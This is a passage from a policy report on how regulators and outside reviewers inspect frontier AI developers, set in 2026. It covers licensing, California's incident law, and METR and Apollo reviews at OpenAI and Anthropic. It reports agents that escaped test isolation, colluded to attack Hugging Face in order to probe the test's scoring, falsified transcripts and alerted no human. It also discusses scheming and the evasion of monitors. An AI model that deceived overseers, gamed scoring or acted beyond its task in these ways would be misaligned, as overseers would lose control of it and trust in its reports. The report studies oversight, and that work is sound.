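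Critics nonetheless call the result a de facto licence. A developer might wait for officials' approval, even though no law requires it, because it hopes to sell to the government and avoid export controls. The delay to the EU's tests of Mythos showed how much those controls can matter. It is unclear how much pressure developers feel, and harder to judge because the administration has not published the framework it completed in August. Outsiders therefore cannot compare what it expects of developers with what happened to each model.

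On 29 September, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to hire auditors a month before anyone has decided what the auditors should check.

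The accord could still give outsiders a view of developers' internal work that they now lack. But evidence from Gujarat suggests that whether it does will depend on who picks the auditors, who sets their pay and whether anybody repeats their checks.

### California's incident reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

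The definition of an incident leaves a large gap. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to evade monitoring can also count, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. A developer might therefore have nothing to report if its model hacked another company during a test but injured no one.

The law also gives the state no right to examine a model or delay its release. It relies on self-reporting, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. The duties for large developers apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million, so each penalty would be less than 0.2% of a company's yearly revenue. A developer that fears a lawsuit or scandal could lose far more by reporting an incident than by hiding it.

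### Proposals for stronger inspection

After the escapes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea, as did Elon Musk. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

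This plan would give inspectors authority much earlier than a pre-release test does. The models that escaped in the summer did their damage inside the developers' own testing programmes, so a check just before release would have come too late. An embedded evaluator, meaning an outside reviewer who works inside a company for weeks or months with some of an employee's access, could see how staff use an unreleased model and whether its test environment is secure. Resident inspectors observe nuclear plants from the inside in a similar way, and their experience suggests that an evaluator would also need specialists to call on.

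American lawmakers have proposed that developers be able to suspend or shut down their models when they face severe risks, Soares reports. Such a kill switch would make an order to stop easier to carry out, but it would not help an inspector find out that one was needed.

Another proposal is for the government to certify private auditors, who would examine a whole company and not only its models. They would check its security, its internal use of unreleased models and how its managers handle warnings, which the EU's powers mostly don't cover. The government could also draw on more experts without having to employ them all. The nearest precedent is company auditing, although companies choose and pay their own auditors in that system.

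| Arrangement | What an outsider could see | Could it stop a developer? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents and, on request, the model, its weights and its code | Yes, but the Commission must justify it |
| US executive order of June 2026 | A model before release, if the developer agrees | Not formally |
| White House accord | What a company shows the auditor it hires | No |
| California's law | Reports of some incidents | No |
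| Amodei's November plan | Test results and daily work inside the company | Yes, including during training |
| Certified private auditors | The whole company | Only if the law makes a good audit a condition of operating |

### The argument over licensing

Amodei's plan comes close to a licence because the government could stop a developer before it trains a model. One argument for requiring a full licence is that developers know much more than regulators. A developer has run thousands of tests on a model that the regulator may never have seen. If the regulator has to prove that the model is dangerous before stopping it, the developer benefits from whatever it hasn't disclosed. A licence shifts the burden of proof to the developer, which has to wait until it provides convincing evidence of safety.

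Earlier cases support putting the burden of proof on the developer. According to the Government Accountability Office, nuclear officials let the Davis-Besse plant keep running because they lacked direct proof of a leak. Volkswagen, by contrast, had to explain its emissions before regulators would approve its next diesel cars. But a licence offers little assurance if regulators don't ask the right questions, as the approval of the 737 MAX showed.

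Supporters also argue that the threat of a lawsuit gives developers too little reason to be careful when the harm could exceed what they can pay. A developer worth $100 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage would bear at most a tenth of the cost, and if many people died, no payment could undo it. Sceptics reply that such disasters are speculative, while the delay to useful medicines or software is certain. That is a reasonable objection to licensing every model, but it is weaker for a few models whose developers themselves warn of catastrophe.

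The most common objection is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, used the phrase to describe Amodei's November plan. The suspicion is understandable when the heads of leading developers ask for rules. The agency would also need staff who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for developers or hope to. Supporters can reply that weak oversight leaves the same companies with even more control, and that a regulator can rotate its inspectors and publish their findings. The FAA's experience with Boeing suggests that capture is a real danger even when the rules are good on paper.

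A licence could also entrench large firms by raising costs for their rivals. A $10 million application, for example, would cost 0.05% of annual revenue for a developer earning $20 billion a year, and 10% for one earning $100 million. Governments could reduce the problem by licensing only models above a high threshold of computing power or ability. Smaller developers would then avoid the cost until they reached the frontier. But computing gets cheaper every year, so more firms would cross the threshold, and officials would have to keep raising it without exempting dangerous models.

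Some critics worry more about arbitrary power, since an official who can withhold a licence can also punish a developer for its politics or demand unrelated favours. Legal safeguards can limit this. In the EU, a developer has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it, and the Court of Justice can cancel the fine. A licensing law could require published criteria, written reasons and a deadline for each decision. An informal system has none of these protections, so the objection applies at least as strongly to a de facto licence as to a legal one.

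The lack of agreed standards is harder to answer. A nuclear inspector can compare a leak with a limit in gallons per minute, but nobody has a similar number for how likely a model is to deceive its developer. A regulator that had to decide whether a model was "safe" might approve almost everything or reject models on a hunch. Regulators may have to examine many models before better standards emerge, which is an argument for giving them access before a general power to refuse approval.

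Regulators can set some licence conditions without a theory of what makes a model safe. A licence could require a developer to show that its test environments are sealed, to report every escape within days and to admit inspectors on demand. An outside team could check the seal by trying to break out. The escapes of summer 2026 suggest that several leading developers would have failed that check.

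## Frontier AI developers: what outside reviewers have been shown

American AI developers admit inspectors only by agreement. Developers also negotiate what reviewers may see, whom they may question and what they may publish. These terms varied a good deal in 2026, and comparing them helps show which matter most.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, on a test of hacking skill. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside account. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit,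 to investigate.

The three investigators found that many agents had impossible tasks and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but the investigators found none that tried to alert a human.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions in advance. Six concerned the models, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the hacking test had contributed to the misconduct. It also set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning,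 and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version.

These terms left out much of what an accident inquiry normally covers. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the company's plans to prevent another one. After the Boeing door plug blowout, by contrast, federal investigators examined the company's training and the regulator's oversight and found fault with both.

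The investigation's dates also excluded relevant events. By OpenAI's own account, agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and kept breaking into its systems after 13 July. Nor were the investigators free to examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has since sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general alleges the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

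On site, the reviewers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

### What the second and third visits changed

OpenAI originally planned one two-day visit. It supplied about 80 transcripts, each recording what one agent did and how it reasoned, and then about 200 more. The complete message archive arrived late on the last day. The investigators wrote in their draft that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they were unsure how OpenAI had compiled the records. On 3 August they sent a list of the data they would need to be sure of seeing everything relevant. OpenAI chose to proceed with the existing records and let the investigators describe what was missing, because collecting the rest would take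 much longer.

During a second two-day visit, the investigators measured that gap by drawing 100 messages at random and searching their transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the agent for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

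OpenAI then invited the investigators back a third time and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. OpenAI had found these transcripts with a simple search for agents that used the main message board. In a new random sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and another six to a likely author. They concluded that they now had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

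If the first transcripts had been a random 30% of the total and only three agents had misbehaved, the detection formula gives a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) that the transcripts would have included at least one of them. With 90% coverage, the chance is 99.9%. The first set was not random, however. OpenAI had assembled it by searching for signs of a break-in, so it was likely to leave out agents that had done other things.

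The investigators also used the extra records to correct their findings. They had thought that a word in many of the messages referred to a phase of a project, but learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name. They discovered that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, apparently as small experiments, which an earlier search for deception had missed. They could also work out how the agents' joint projects had developed, because they now knew who had written and read most of the messages.

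OpenAI deserves credit for the two extra visits, which no law required. Under the original plan, respected investigators would have published a report based on less than a third of the relevant activity. They would have warned readers that the records were incomplete, but couldn't have said by how much. Tracing a random sample of messages took little effort and showed how much was missing. Other inspectors could use the same method wherever an operator selects the records they see.

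The three investigators had more records than they could read, so they had OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators were relying on a model whose copies they were investigating. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any. Using another company's model would have reduced this worry, but it would have required OpenAI to expose its records to a competitor's system.

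### Why the investigators accepted the terms

The investigators said that OpenAI had been very forthcoming, had shared more data when asked and had set a strong precedent. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also disclosed that worry about discouraging AI developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but stood by its substance.

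Critics think the terms were too restrictive. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, called the result "not exactly a complete study", pointing to the short visits and the reliance on AI agents. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites the investigation's narrow scope and OpenAI's power to redact as evidence that nobody has settled how much authority an auditor should have.

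The report described hundreds of OpenAI's agents knowingly taking part in an attack, which was hardly gentle on the company. The defence is therefore fairly convincing on the facts within the report's scope. It is weaker on emphasis and tone, because readers cannot know what the investigators would have written if they had not needed OpenAI's goodwill. The pollution auditors in Gujarat depended on the plants for their fees. METR takes no fees, but it depends on developers for access, which they can withhold just as easily.

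Outsiders can sometimes find incidents without any access. In late August 2026, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd searched the open web and found two months of unauthorised activity by AI agents on a public wiki. TNW reports that OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks without making it public. Like the road tests that exposed Volkswagen, the search took place somewhere the company did not control. Such searches can only find misconduct that leaves public traces, and much of what agents do inside a company leaves none.

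### A report that four companies could not veto

METR had obtained better terms earlier in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also supplied non-public information on how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which of its secrets METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report and saw a draft only a week before publication.

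METR studied the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to stop, and it expected this to change within months. The July attack was consistent with that warning. But METR's assessment ended in mid-March, about two months before OpenAI's agents are known to have begun using message boards in training. A yearly inspection could easily miss changes this fast.

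The agreement also let any company withdraw without the public finding out, so a company could have read a damaging private report and left without outsiders knowing it had taken part. An American drug factory inspector, by contrast, can treat a refusal as a violation in itself. METR also admitted that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and that it had tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Such comparisons would have helped regulators decide which developer to examine first.

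These terms did not become the norm. In June, before the attack, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published.

### The October dispute over publication

After the summer's incidents, the companies promised outside reviewers more access. On 12 September Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators who could publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" for outside assessors. The White House accord later that month also called for independent evaluation but did not specify how it should work.

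Within a week, Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that both companies expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for now, but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government funds, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

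On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published a letter setting out minimum conditions for independence. One condition was that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they examine. A joint programme of this size makes that hard to meet, even if Faculty's staff are honest.

In October Reuters reported that both developers had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still, on 5 October, asking for strict editorial control. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring them from working inside two developers at the same time.

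Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it was not asking to approve the full text of reports, but that it would redact confidential information. It said evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

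Anthropic's distinction between old and new evaluators is worrying because a new firm has less reputation to protect and more reason to please its client. If Anthropic counts Faculty as new, it could approve the reports of an evaluator that it also pays. The proposed safeguards against leaks also have drawbacks. Employees may speak less freely when a colleague is watching the interview. If each evaluator could work at only one company, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a favorable report reflected a safe developer or a lenient evaluator. Comparisons between nuclear inspectors have the same problem.

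### METR's work inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. A Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), adds that they can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

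METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors.

In a separate METR project on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic controlled the evidence but not the conclusions. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the study ran from 12 August to 29 October and that METR had access to training data, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

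The public can check little of what outside reviewers have been shown. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. They were allowed to disclose this, and included a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss.

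Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what had caused the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that concerned METR.

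This is a stronger argument for secrecy than most operators have, because describing a faulty valve does not help anyone build a more dangerous reactor. Secrecy also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, and outsiders cannot judge which motive mattered more. One solution is for a second evaluator to see the same evidence and publish its own conclusion, which would serve the purpose of Gujarat's back-checks without releasing any secrets. A second conclusion would be especially useful here because METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

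### OpenAI's four assessments

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compiled the terms:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
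| METR | Misconduct by a model in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, with no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Some of this access goes well beyond what reviewers usually get. Apollo Research will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, with access to unreleased models, training data and checkpoints (versions of models saved during training). Apollo had argued that testing a finished model is not enough to find out whether it is scheming, or hiding its real aims, and that reviewers also need to see what the training rewarded and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it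 hopes to do more such work, but a drug factory inspector who could test only finished pills would have a similar complaint.

Apollo's publication terms are also better than METR's were in June. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal.

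Critics say this still falls far short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Von Arx says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. An employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance can contact Apollo's assessment team, but Apollo must then inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

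That rule will probably deter the employees an inspector would most want to talk to. Miners at Upper Big Branch were afraid to complain even though they could do so anonymously. OpenAI employees may be particularly cautious because the company recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation. According to thezvi, OpenAI accused them of sharing information inappropriately during outside safety work. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said that OpenAI was quietly abandoning Altman's promise. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, employees can see that talking to outsiders is risky.

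OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Both points are reasonable for a pilot, and thezvi welcomed the four projects as worthwhile research. He also noted a larger gap, that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Nuclear inspectors spend much of their working day on this kind of check.

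### What access, data and computing power can each achieve

Developers resist giving reviewers access to a model's internals partly because they fear leaks. Reviewers could accept less access if more data or computing power would make up for it. Goyal and colleagues tested this with simulated audits.

In each audit, a small neural network called a probe acted as the auditor. The researchers varied the number of queries it could make (data), its size (computing power) and how much of the model it could see (access). At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the model's answer. The next level added the raw score behind the answer, and the last added the model's hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between question and answer. The researchers trained probes with many combinations of the three resources, tried several designs for each combination and kept the best result.

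They then looked for different combinations of resources that gave equally good audits. If little access with many queries worked as well as full access with few, one resource could replace the other. If extra access made no difference whatever else the auditor had, negotiating for it was pointless.

| Audit task | Models audited | Queries allowed | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | Data and computing power |
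| Detect whether a developer has reported the response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | Access, especially to the early layers |
| Detect lies in a model's replies | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | Access to the first hidden layer that the auditor reaches |

The first task measured the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups:

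gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

An auditor can measure the gap between a model's approval rates for two groups without looking inside the model, but an accurate estimate requires enough queries. Suppose the model approves 60% of one group's loan applications and 45% of the other's. If the auditor counts the answers to 50 queries from each group, the estimate of this 15-point gap will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. With 5,000 queries from each group, the typical error falls to about one point.

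In the second task, the developer cheats by giving the auditor a real answer to a different question. Each false answer looks normal, like Ranbaxy's forged test records, so an auditor who sees only answers has little evidence of cheating. The early layers probably help because they still closely reflect the input, so a mismatch with the auditor's question is easier to notice.

In the detection formula, more queries increase the number of looks, while deeper access raises *r*, the chance that an auditor who is looking at a fault recognises it. More looks can make up for a low *r*, but not for one close to zero. If a developer offers extra queries instead of internal access, they may therefore be a reasonable substitute in a fairness audit but nearly worthless when the auditor suspects manipulation.

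For detecting lies, access beyond the first hidden layer helped little, and more data and computing power helped modestly. On kinds of lies that the probes had not been trained on, more access sometimes failed to help, but more computing power still helped. This result may be the most relevant in practice, because an auditor of a new model will often face unfamiliar kinds of deception.

Stephen Casper and co-authors argued in 2024 that querying a model is not enough for a rigorous audit. The simulations support this claim for manipulation and lies, but less so for fairness. Goyal and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. A team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while one that could only send queries failed. Planted-fault tests like this would help regulators measure their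 detection rate, but one experiment is not enough to estimate how often deeper access changes the result.

The simulations leave out most of what an inspector of a whole company has to do. Goyal and colleagues say their method is for researchers in controlled settings, who know the right answer to each audit and can train probes on labelled examples. A real inspector often does not know what kind of fault to look for. The simulations also specify which model to examine, whereas a developer may have dozens, including some it has not told the inspector about.

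In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI raised the investigators' computing allowance tenfold between the first and third visits, which helped them read faster. But more computing could not help them find events in transcripts they did not have, and they needed employees to explain how OpenAI had assembled its records. Goyal and colleagues suggest extending their method to logs and documents, which would bring it closer to a real inspection. Interviews would be much harder to simulate.

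### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels so that people who learn a developer has passed an audit can tell how much the auditor saw. They think audits should cover the whole company, including its security, computing hardware and decisions, because a model can cause harm without ever going on sale.

| Level | Typical length | Access the auditor needs | What it could still miss |
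|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training logs, records of decisions and incidents, and interviews across the company | Faults in systems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
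| 3: high | Several years | All models and training data, and any relevant employee, process or decision | Tampering with the monitoring systems, or collusion between several parties |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspection of hardware, and visits at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At the first level, the auditor relies mostly on what the company says. At the second, it draws conclusions mainly from evidence it has gathered, but still assumes the company is not actively deceiving it. Only audits at the top two levels are designed to catch a company that is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought level 3 was very difficult at best and level 4 was not yet feasible.

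The 2026 reviews do not fit neatly into these levels. The Hugging Face investigators had less time than level 1 suggests but saw detailed internal records that level 1 does not require. Apollo's four months at OpenAI will have the length and much of the technical access of level 2. But level 2 also requires governance records and interviews with staff in safety, security, policy and product teams, and Apollo's published terms offer much less of that. METR's work inside Anthropic may come closest to level 2, depending on what METR's staff can see in practice.

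A single number for an auditor's access could therefore hide important differences. Reporting technical access, access to people and freedom to publish separately would be more informative. Otherwise, a company could advertise a high level of access because it had shared its model's weights, while keeping the auditor away from the engineers who were worried about the model.

The levels are also an untested proposal. A level 2 audit would probably find more than a level 1 audit, but no study has compared the two at the same company. Several contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, and would benefit if developers had to buy more of them.

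*Frontier AI Auditing* addresses some of the weaknesses in the voluntary reviews. It proposes that auditors assume the worst if a company refuses access without a good reason, as the pollution board in Surat did with missing readings. From level 3 upwards, someone other than the company must pay the auditor. An oversight body modelled on the American board that inspects company auditors would check the auditors' work.

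Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Even the highest figure is small for a company with billions in revenue. But the Hugging Face investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days, not counting salaries, so an audit that requires reading the records of thousands of agents could cost considerably more.
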